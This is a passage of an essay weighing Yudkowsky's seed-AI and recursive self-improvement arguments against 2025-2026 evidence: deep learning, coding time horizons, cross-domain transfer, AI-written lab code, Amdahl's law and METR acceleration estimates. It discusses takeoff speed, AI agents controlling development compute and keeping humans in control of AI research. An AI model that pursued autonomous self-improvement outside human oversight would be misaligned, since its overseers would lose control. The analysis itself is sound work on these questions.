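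Yudkowsky thought AI projects had also wasted good ideas by treating each one as the essence of intelligence. When an idea fell short, the field dropped it. EURISKO's self-modifying rules might have made a useful tool inside other programs, but researchers treated the program as a failed hypothesis, and almost nobody reused the rules. Early promoters of neural networks boasted that the networks used the same parallel architecture as the human brain. Yudkowsky replied that the promoters should have compared them to an earthworm's brain at most.

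Yudkowsky's main technical argument was that AI programs which stored knowledge as links between words lacked the levels beneath the words, such as senses and concepts. A computer chip, for comparison, adds using a few rules for combining bits. Researchers who didn't know this might try to store every sum as a separate fact. For 32-bit numbers they would need a table with eighteen billion billion entries, and they might conclude that arithmetic takes an endless supply of common sense. Yudkowsky believed the designers of these AI programs had made the same mistake at several levels. If somebody gave every word in such a program a random new name, nobody could work out which one had meant "hamburger" and which "chair". He cited the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who likened the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary.

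He didn't think complexity alone would produce a mind. A mind needed the right parts doing the right things, and he expected the problem to be harder than it looked, even to people who accepted this.

### What training did instead

A large language model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, with random values. A training program gives it a passage of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and measures the error *L*. It then changes every weight *w* a little:

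*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The last term is the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows, and *η* is a small step size. This method is called gradient descent. After training on trillions of words, the network can translate, discuss a contract and write a program, although no programmer wrote code specifically for any of these tasks. People design the network's general layout, choose the data and arrange later rounds of practice, but the code for its core can fit into a few hundred lines.

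This result counts against the dictionary argument. The network starts in much the same position as Harnad's reader, because each piece of a word is an arbitrary number to it. Given enough text, it learned to write sensibly about hamburgers and chairs from the patterns in which words occur together. Many newer models also train on images, but models trained only on text already had a wide range of abilities. Yudkowsky was right that a few thousand hand-entered links between words were hopeless, but he didn't foresee what a simple method could extract from a large part of everything people have written.

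The surprise was consistent with his essay, which accepted that neural networks could learn anything with a gradual enough path to the solution. A program that changes itself at random has to find out by trial which changes help, whereas the gradient shows which way to adjust every weight at once. Broad ability turned out to have a gradual enough path, at a price large companies could pay.

Deep learning refutes Yudkowsky's requirement that people design the cognitive parts, but he may still be right that a mind has many interdependent parts, since training can produce parts too. Networks that recognise images develop edge detectors in their early layers without anyone programming them, and a language model may contain a great deal of specialised machinery that nobody has yet identified. Evolution also built the human supersystem without a designer.

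The claim that general ability comes before recursive self-improvement also holds. Gradient descent is a fixed procedure that people run from outside, so a model in training isn't improving the procedure that improves it. That procedure produced general ability first, and the experiments in self-modification followed. Learning, rather than self-improvement, let the builders avoid most of the design work that Yudkowsky had predicted, though they paid for computation and data instead.

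### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind presented in October 2017, was an early sign of how much design a learning method could replace. It learned without records of human games or hand-made descriptions of what matters on the board. It passed the human level after three days of playing against itself and became the strongest version of AlphaGo at that time. Earlier versions used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, though it still searched ahead through possible continuations.

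Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as support for his side of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, huge rise in an AI's ability.) As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hanson doubted that architecture mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised components, which many companies would have to supply. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any professional, without any program rewriting itself. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM", and admitted that the outcome was more extreme than the position he had taken.

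This is a reasonable argument against Hanson, but it also counts against the 2002 essay. AlphaGo Zero, a simpler program with fewer hand-made parts, had beaten its more elaborate predecessors, as someone with physics envy would have predicted. Yudkowsky could answer that Go is one game with perfectly clear rules, and he said that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. Hanson similarly replied that the best evidence on whether broad, powerful systems need to be complex is the complexity of actual systems like that, and that one narrow program relying mainly on one simple tool reveals little. By Hanson's standard, large language models are much better evidence than AlphaGo Zero because they are broad. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended against Hanson.

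### Stumbling into general intelligence

In 2022, Nate Soares was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, and people kept asking him why it had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger answered that recursive self-improvement had been a correct argument against mistaken views held at the time, such as the view that machines could never go far beyond people. They said the important conclusion, that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans behind, didn't depend on anyone building a seed AI.

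They did think that seed AI had been Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took off. In 2003 nothing in AI worked very well, so it was natural to suppose that progress would have to wait until somebody understood intelligence. That person could then write a small, clean program and let it do the hard work of improving itself. They stressed that "clean" didn't mean coding everything by hand. Instead, people gained little understanding but found brute-force methods that worked anyway. Their "big update" was that humans might "fumble their way to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, and that it might do remarkable things before it did much self-improvement. They conceded that MIRI's staff had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. As late as January 2015, Soares gave it only a 10–40% chance of going all the way to AGI.

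One reader objected that the post made seed AI sound like a debating point, when the Singularity Institute had planned to build one. The institute's early documents support the reader. But the concession holds regardless of the institute's motives. It strengthens the claim about order, but it also weakens the case for building a seed AI, because if people can reach general intelligence without understanding it, they don't need a program designed to understand itself.

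Learning the starting system may also delay recursive self-improvement. In the discussion below the post, Soares wrote that recursive self-improvement is easier to start in a clean mind than in a huge opaque model. He and Bensinger thought that if the first general AI is messy enough, it might master nanotechnology before it could understand its own workings. A trained network has, on a vast scale, the weakness that Yudkowsky saw in his built-in counter of billiard balls. It works, but its weights aren't organized into labelled steps that anyone could vary. In this respect it is more like a human brain than the seed AI of 2002.

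A language model can read the program that trained it, which is ordinary code, even though it can't easily interpret its own weights. It can change that program or the training data and train a successor without understanding the inside of either network. Because the weights are opaque, the model can't improve itself by editing them directly. It has to use a slower method, in which each change may need an expensive training run to show whether it helped.

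### A sense for code

Yudkowsky suggested that a sense he called a "codic modality" might let a young AI program better than people. He compared human programmers to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to place one pixel at a time.

*What is a codic cortex?*, a mailing-list reply by Yudkowsky (2000), explained that such a sense "doesn't write code. It sees code." A person reading a program for noughts and crosses works out what each line ought to do, one at a time, and soon loses track of how the lines fit together. An AI with a codic modality would take in the whole program at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It would notice small features first, such as an instruction that follows a pointer without checking that it leads anywhere, and then larger ones, such as how neatly the program divides into modules. One way to build this sense was to run each line on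 perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, which would give a rough picture of what the line does. Yudkowsky insisted that a sense is useless without a larger mind that can form concepts from what it picks out, so even this shortcut began with a general intelligence, though possibly a primitive one.

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, Hall thought it improbable that a specialised organ could be much better at programming than the rest of the mind was at everything else. He called programming "AI-complete", meaning that nobody can fully automate it without solving the whole problem of AI. He agreed that computers are good at the bookkeeping, but said the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program is supposed to simulate or control. As evidence, he cited automatic programming, a branch of AI that tried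 until the early 1980s to turn a customer's specifications into working code. A veteran of its last big project told him that it failed because no program could understand the specifications without general intelligence.

Hall also doubted that a human-level AI would know how to improve itself. The average person knows nothing about how an AI works, and an AI that could significantly improve its own code would have to outdo thousands of experts, each of whom has spent a career practicing one technique. Humans also already get better at programming without modifying their neurons. Hall wrote his first 10,000 lines of code on punched cards, and he could later do the work of a whole box of cards in a few lines of a better language.

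The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in reply to Soares's post. By 2022, real systems were writing code, and they had learned to do it using much the same styles and tools as human programmers. He saw no sign of a new perceptual sense, and programming did not seem to be advancing much faster than other skills. He expected AI to reach the human level in software at about the same time as in other work, which was one reason he expected a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky did.

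By 2026 AI models could program well enough to test all three views. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time a human needs for software tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra had guessed in January that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she thought that much too low. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

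The exact numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. Equal ratios also don't mean equal progress. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models, so going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. But no plausible correction would show that these models are poor programmers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

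The same METR update also covered tasks that can't be graded automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Yudkowsky was right that an AI could become an outstanding programmer while people were still better at some other things, but he was wrong about how. Nobody designed a sense for code, his "codic modality", into these models. They learned programming from text along with everything else, and then practised on problems that a computer could check. Training may have given them something like a codic modality, since they take in thousands of lines together, but they also write a program piece by piece, run it and read the error messages,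 as Christiano observed.

Hall was right that the best programmer would not be a specialised module in an otherwise weak system. The models that write the best code can also discuss medicine and history. But he was wrong if "AI-complete" means that a machine must match people at everything before it can program for a week. Christiano described the mechanism best but underestimated how far AI's ability at checkable work would exceed its other abilities. His forecast looks better for AI research as a whole, because research includes designing evaluations as well as writing code.

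### Does ability in one field spread to others?

The feedback Yudkowsky described works only if gains in one skill also improve the abilities behind other skills. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether this happens by training models in one field and evaluating them in others.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models that had become good at mathematics and found that most failed to transfer their gains to other fields. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems in two ways. When the model learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions, its score on a programming benchmark fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, and it became much worse at following instructions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised its programming score to 40.6% and its score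 on hard science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%.

To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues divided the average relative gain in other fields by the average relative gain in mathematics. The reinforcement-trained model scored about 80% for other kinds of reasoning, where 100% would mean an average relative gain as large as in mathematics. However, a test with a low starting score can dominate an average of relative gains. Nearly nine-tenths of the gain outside mathematics came from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, where the model rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same starting model on ACPBench in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, it scored 54.3% rather than 10.7%. Much of the apparent gain in planning may therefore have come from how Huan and colleagues ran or marked the test.

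Cheng and colleagues also gave the same mathematics training to Google's Gemma-3-12B. These are some of the scores before and after reinforcement learning, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
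| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Both models improved at mathematics, but their performance on science, planning and tool use moved in opposite directions. This may be partly because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not.

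Cheng and colleagues explained the pattern by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In their idealised model, training leaves only the strategies that it favoured, in their original proportions. If *S* is the set of favoured strategies and *M* the set that works on a new problem, the chance of choosing a working strategy becomes

*P*(*S* ∩ *M*) / *P*(*S*),

where *P* is the probability before training. Suppose a model uses algebra half the time, a search through cases 30% of the time and analogy 20% of the time, and mathematics training favours the first two. On a programming problem that only a search can solve, its chance of choosing well rises from 30% to 37.5%. On a problem that needs an analogy, it falls from 20% to zero. The real models were less tidy. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 2.66 different strategies after training, down from 3.24, but about one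 answer in eight used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier attempts at the same question.

Practice in programming, the skill a seed AI would rely on most, has equally mixed effects on other kinds of reasoning. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier findings that training on code can help with reasoning unrelated to programming, perhaps because code is consistent and unambiguous. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on code with reinforcement learning. The version that already followed instructions improved on most tests of mathematics and logic, with its MATH500 score rising from 69% to 72%. The base version's score fell from 56.4% to 50.8%, apparently in part because it had learned rigid formatting habits that hid its answers.

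*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average gains of up to 5.33 points in mathematics from training on code alone. But *Parallel-SFT* (2026) found that practice in one programming language did little for an 8-billion-weight Llama model in another, even though those skills are much closer than code and mathematics. Some apparent transfer also comes from a teacher model rather than from practice on code. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models got better at mathematics while learning from a stronger model's guidance on code or science questions, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the subject.

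How much a model gains from practice seems to depend largely on what it already knows. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any one of these raised its mathematics score, by 18 to 26 points. Its score on a logic test, however, rose from 21% to 98% after training on logic but only to 30% after training on mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggested that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in its original training, which almost any practice could bring out, but little of this kind of logic. The order of training also mattered. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 25% in science, compared with 41% for one trained in the reverse order.

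If that explanation is right, spillover depends on the system already having broad ability, which fits Yudkowsky's order. The same round of practice can also improve one ability, leave another unchanged and damage a third.

A model can also use programming to do better at other tasks without further training. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), researchers let ordinary models write and run code while working on a problem. On a task involving typing errors, these models scored 70.2% on average, compared with 52.3% when they reasoned in words and 57.8% for models trained specifically to reason. This is close to Yudkowsky's second loop, in which an AI writes routines to support its own thinking, although here people set up the arrangement.

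For self-improvement, the most valuable spillover would be into learning and judging, because every later round depends on them. The evidence is limited but encouraging. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), models that practised using a teacher's comments on mathematics problems also made better use of comments on their code, though their first attempts were no better than before. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a model trained only on code to judge answers. On a standard test of such judges, it scored 79.9% in mathematics and 83.0% in ordinary conversation, compared with 75.0% and 80.6% for an established general-purpose judge. A better judge of code may therefore also be slightly better at judging other work, provided it starts from a model that already knows something about that work.

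## How much of their own improvement do AI systems do in 2026?

AI companies now use their models to write the software, run the experiments and check the results that go into the next models, so some version of Yudkowsky's loop already runs outside the published experiments. The companies have published much more about how much of this work their models do than about how much of the progress the models cause.

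### Yudkowsky's three scales

Yudkowsky's 2002 essay contains a way to measure this. He expected a young seed AI to develop through stages, which he called epochs, and listed four on each of three scales. The first scale, for understanding code, is already familiar. He numbered the stages, and the italic labels below are only for convenience.

| Stage | Understanding of its own code | Sparse to recursive improvement | Balance of human and AI work |
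|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Rearranging*: the AI rewrites code without changing the method | *Fixed routines*: it makes every change its routines can find, then stops | *Negligible*: it helps no more than an ordinary compiler |
| 2 | *Purpose*: it knows what a piece of code is for | *Search*: it gets steady gains from exponentially growing computation | *Occasional*: it improves a few components but doesn't noticeably speed up the programmers |
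| 3 | *Invention*: it can relate a simple measure of usefulness to an algorithm, and so invent and test new ones | *Continuous*: it always has more improvements in view, but only the programmers open up new kinds | *Strong domination by programmers*: it does much of the work, but progress comes from their ideas |
| 4 | *Whole mind*: it understands how its code produces intelligence and can add a new process | *Recursive*: its own improvements sometimes open up new kinds | *Weak domination by programmers*: it makes the same kinds of improvement as they do, but they are ahead |

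Under strong domination, the AI may write most of the code, and the system may even depend on its work, but almost all real progress comes from the programmers' creativity. A programmer thinks of a better kind of memory, say, and the AI builds it. Under weak domination, the AI has ideas of that sort too. The programmers stay ahead because their ideas are better, or because they have more working time than a slow AI. Weak domination is therefore the more advanced stage. (The terms have nothing to do with weak and strong self-improvement.)

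Yudkowsky deliberately ended all three lists before the point where an AI contributes more than its programmers or works without them, so a system could reach the bottom of every column in the table and still need people.

He was picturing one program and a small team. A company in 2026 has thousands of employees and can run very many copies of a model day and night. The copies can work more total hours than the company's researchers, so if the researchers still lead, it must be for some reason other than working time.

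### Inventing algorithms

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), has improved some of the systems it runs on. A person gives AlphaEvolve a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes to the program, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version. It keeps the promising versions, and Gemini builds on them in the next round.

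Google found that one of AlphaEvolve's programs, which helps assign jobs to machines in the company's data centres, recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix-multiplication routine by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, and sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine, by 32%.

In the second case Gemini shortened its own training, which completed a feedback loop. But halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and estimated that each cycle of the loop took months.

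Anthropic runs a smaller test of the same ability on every new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend mainly on how inefficient the starting code is, so they are no reason to expect real training runs to become 52 times faster. Comparing models with each other and with people is more informative.

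In both cases, someone had already chosen the measure of success and the AI only had to connect it to an algorithm, which fits the invention stage.

An internal Anthropic model produced a more impressive invention, a proof from October 2026 about two computing problems. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the standard method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and they had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened the model's proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refuted both assumptions by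 reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

For a list of a billion numbers, *n*²/*n*<sup>1.9992</sup> is about 1.017, so the new method would save less than 2% of the steps even without any overheads. The model wasn't working on itself, and the result doesn't make AI training cheaper. But the result does rule out the idea that language models can only recombine methods their makers already know.

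There is no clear public example of the whole-mind stage. A model can make a training routine faster without understanding how its own intelligence works, and that understanding is hard to acquire because trained networks are opaque. Chen and colleagues caution, however, that outsiders know about the most advanced work only from what the laboratories choose to publish.

### Who decides what to try?

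By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs. These figures come from *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that Anthropic published on 4 June 2026. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic was then preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to make its models look impressive. The essay is nevertheless fairly candid about what Claude couldn't do.

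Favaro and Clark reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It did much worse at choosing goals, and people were still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach has reached a dead end. One employee described an arrangement close to strong domination, in which people have the ideas and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

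Anthropic also tried to measure part of this judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

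The comparison favored the models because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If win rates of 64% on the first set and 20% on the second are typical, a model would match the researcher overall only if the researcher chose badly in about two-thirds of decisions. The improvement over five months is real evidence, but the test measures the choice of the next step in an investigation and provides little evidence about whether the investigation was worth starting.

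A project from April 2026 comes closer to weak domination. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They came up with the hypotheses and designed all the experiments themselves.

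So the agents supplied the creativity as well as the labour, at least within this project. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Chen and colleagues divide the difficulty of setting research directions into checking whether an answer is good and deciding which questions are worth answering. The agents had a reliable score to work with, so they didn't fully face either difficulty.

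Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, describes how some components of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google found that AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

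These figures are compatible, because a person can steer a change without writing much of it. But they don't measure how much the steering mattered, since an engineer who redesigns a faulty plan and one who answers a trivial question may both count as having contributed. Some human involvement is also required by policy, and a company that insists on human oversight will keep reporting it however good its models become.

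On the balance of work, the evidence from 2026 indicates that AI development as a whole is still under what Yudkowsky called strong domination, in which human creativity drives nearly everything. Domination is weak in some areas where somebody has defined the problem and how to score it. Favaro and Clark argued that this should not be reassuring, because paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If they are right, an AI with poor taste in problems could still be responsible for much of the progress, and Yudkowsky's picture of strong domination was never quite accurate, even when humans did all the work.

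In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta argued for keeping people involved in improving AI. They considered fully autonomous self-improvement dangerous and possibly a long way off, and proposed "co-improvement" as a better goal. Developers would train and test AI for its ability to do research with people, from choosing problems to running experiments, much as they had used coding benchmarks to make models better at programming. The researchers would improve along with the models. Weston and Foerster expected this to be faster as well as safer.

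The safety argument for co-improvement is stronger than the speed argument, since people who take part in the research are more likely to understand what it produces. The speed argument holds only while people contribute something the models lack, as they clearly did in late 2025. If models become as good as people at choosing problems, consulting people will slow the work down, and a company that wants co-improvement will have to accept the delay to keep control.

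### Why code is a poor measure of speed

A large share of AI-written code is only weak evidence of a large increase in speed. Compilers have produced nearly all machine code for decades, but we don't credit them with nearly all the programming.

Suppose an AI research project takes a team 100 days without AI help. The team spends 40 days writing code, 30 waiting for training runs and experiments, and 30 deciding what to try, interpreting results and reviewing one another's work. If an AI writes 80% of the code in almost no time, the coding takes eight days instead of 40. The rest of the work still takes 60 days, so the project takes 68 days and the team works 1.47 times as fast. Even if the AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would take 60 days, and the team would work only 1.67 times as fast.

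Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of the original time that goes to work the AI helps with, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*).

Here *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 5. However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), so a tenfold speed-up would require the AI to take over at least 90% of the original work.

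The same 80% of code can also produce different speed-ups. If the team had spent 80 of its 100 days on coding, the project would shrink to 36 days, a speed-up of 2.8. If the original team needed ten extra days to review the AI's code, its speed-up would fall from 1.47 to 1.28. Human review became a new bottleneck at Anthropic as its engineers merged more code, and the company has begun to automate that too. It estimated that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

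The example assumes the team does the same project in the same way, which isn't quite realistic. When code is quick to write, people take on jobs they would otherwise skip. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Such work adds a lot of code but may contribute little to research. But a team that can quickly build a small trial may avoid a long, useless experiment, so automating the code can also shorten the waiting.

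Estimates of the benefit vary widely depending on the measure. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Favaro and Clark said almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey of AI use by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These figures cover different groups of people, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the estimated benefit shrinks as the measure gets closer to the value of the work.

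AI wrote 25% of new code across Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025, and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Yet in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research.

### Has AI development sped up?

Google's finding covers the whole process, from the first idea to the finished model, so it is more relevant than any count of code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that Google's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment.

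In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he was speaking to the Financial Times and did not claim that the loop runs on its own. By the time of the interview, AI agents controlled part of the computing power that Google uses to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

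The two statements needn't conflict. Kavukcuoglu was using "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives in designing, training and debugging its successors. Such help could improve several models and get them released sooner without changing the long-run pace of research. Things may also have changed between the report and the interview, or Google may have adjusted its tone to the occasion, since a company has reason to sound cautious in a safety report and enthusiastic when discussing a run of new products. Google published numbers to support the report and Kavukcuoglu gave none for his remark, so the report deserves more weight, at least for the period it covers.

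METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From that guess, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

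In the invented project above, a speed-up of 1.7 would save about 41 of the 100 days, slightly more than the team spent on coding. If real research divides up in roughly that way, Claude must also have been helping with the experiments or the decisions. Anthropic defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it might reach this threshold very soon. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had, although she worked from the public version of METR's assessment.

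METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed from that version most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Researchers at both organisations also thought that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate of a doubling is the best independent figure available, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it, and the low end of the range is not very far from Google's finding of no significant acceleration. The results may also differ because Anthropic uses AI more effectively in research, or because Google has more work that AI doesn't yet speed up.

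Faster progress has other possible causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that method. It made a new range of improvements possible, and models have since helped to make them.

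This is the distinction between the continuous and recursive stages on Yudkowsky's remaining scale. Current systems are clearly past the search stage, since a model that understands a program can go straight to a promising change. They also have far more possible improvements than anyone has time to pursue, and Favaro and Clark mentioned an explosion of new ideas and tools that exceeded Anthropic's capacity. So they have reached at least the continuous stage. To reach the recursive stage, a model would have to make an improvement that opens up a new kind of improvement, as reasoning models did. A doubled pace doesn't prove this, because a laboratory could double its pace by making familiar kinds of improvement faster. The evidence that Anthropic withheld may include an example, but no company has yet published one.

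## Once an AI can improve itself, how far and how fast does it go?

Yudkowsky claimed that self-improvement follows from general intelligence. That would be true even if an AI that matched its builders improved itself by only 10% and then stopped, but he expected it to improve far more. Whether he was right depends largely on how soon the AI runs out of ways to improve itself and how long each improvement takes.

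### Ladders and dominoes

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a line of dominoes to warn against judging it by the size of its first step. Making a memory search 2% faster is hardly worth the trouble unless it leads to other improvements. How many follow depends on where the line has gaps, which are points where one improvement doesn't lead to the next.

His ladder is about those gaps. An AI that can't find enough improvements at one rung to reach the next stays there until its programmers improve it enough to move up.

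On this view, an AI pauses wherever the next improvement is too far beyond its current abilities. There is no obvious reason for that to happen exactly at the human level, which is just the level evolution had reached when people began building computers. In 1998 Yudkowsky had already placed the first bottleneck below the human level, and he didn't expect a long pause at the human level.

For an AI trained on human writing, though, the human level may be more than an arbitrary point, because beyond it the AI can no longer learn from people who have already solved its problems. The ladder also gives a reason to expect bursts of progress separated by pauses, but it doesn't predict how many rungs there are or how much time passes between them.

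### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson put the opposing case to Yudkowsky on the mailing list that September. Humans had long been improving themselves, he wrote, and by a six-year-old's standard of intelligence (how much someone knows and can do) they were vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago. He thought this record was the best available guide to what a seed AI would do, and he found it discouraging. He argued that smarter creatures are better at making any particular improvement, but they make the easy and valuable ones first, so the remaining ones are harder. Growth is also social, since a whole economy improves together, and most of it comes from many small gains because big, easy ones are very rare. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of big, easy gains in its own design.

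Yudkowsky replied that the record was about a different kind of system. Evolution improves humans, whereas a seed AI improves itself, and he expected this to produce a very different trajectory. He thought progress would be very easy or very hard, but seldom in between, because each gain in intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to find the next or doesn't. He also read the record differently, seeing human evolution as long periods of stability broken by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, and the history of AI as a few big successes in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". When Hanson asked what his conclusions could rest on, if not on comparisons with other cases of growing intelligence, Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the seed AI himself and was reasoning from how he thought it would work. He admitted that he wasn't certain, and that a long period of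 adding computers and adjusting the code would come first.

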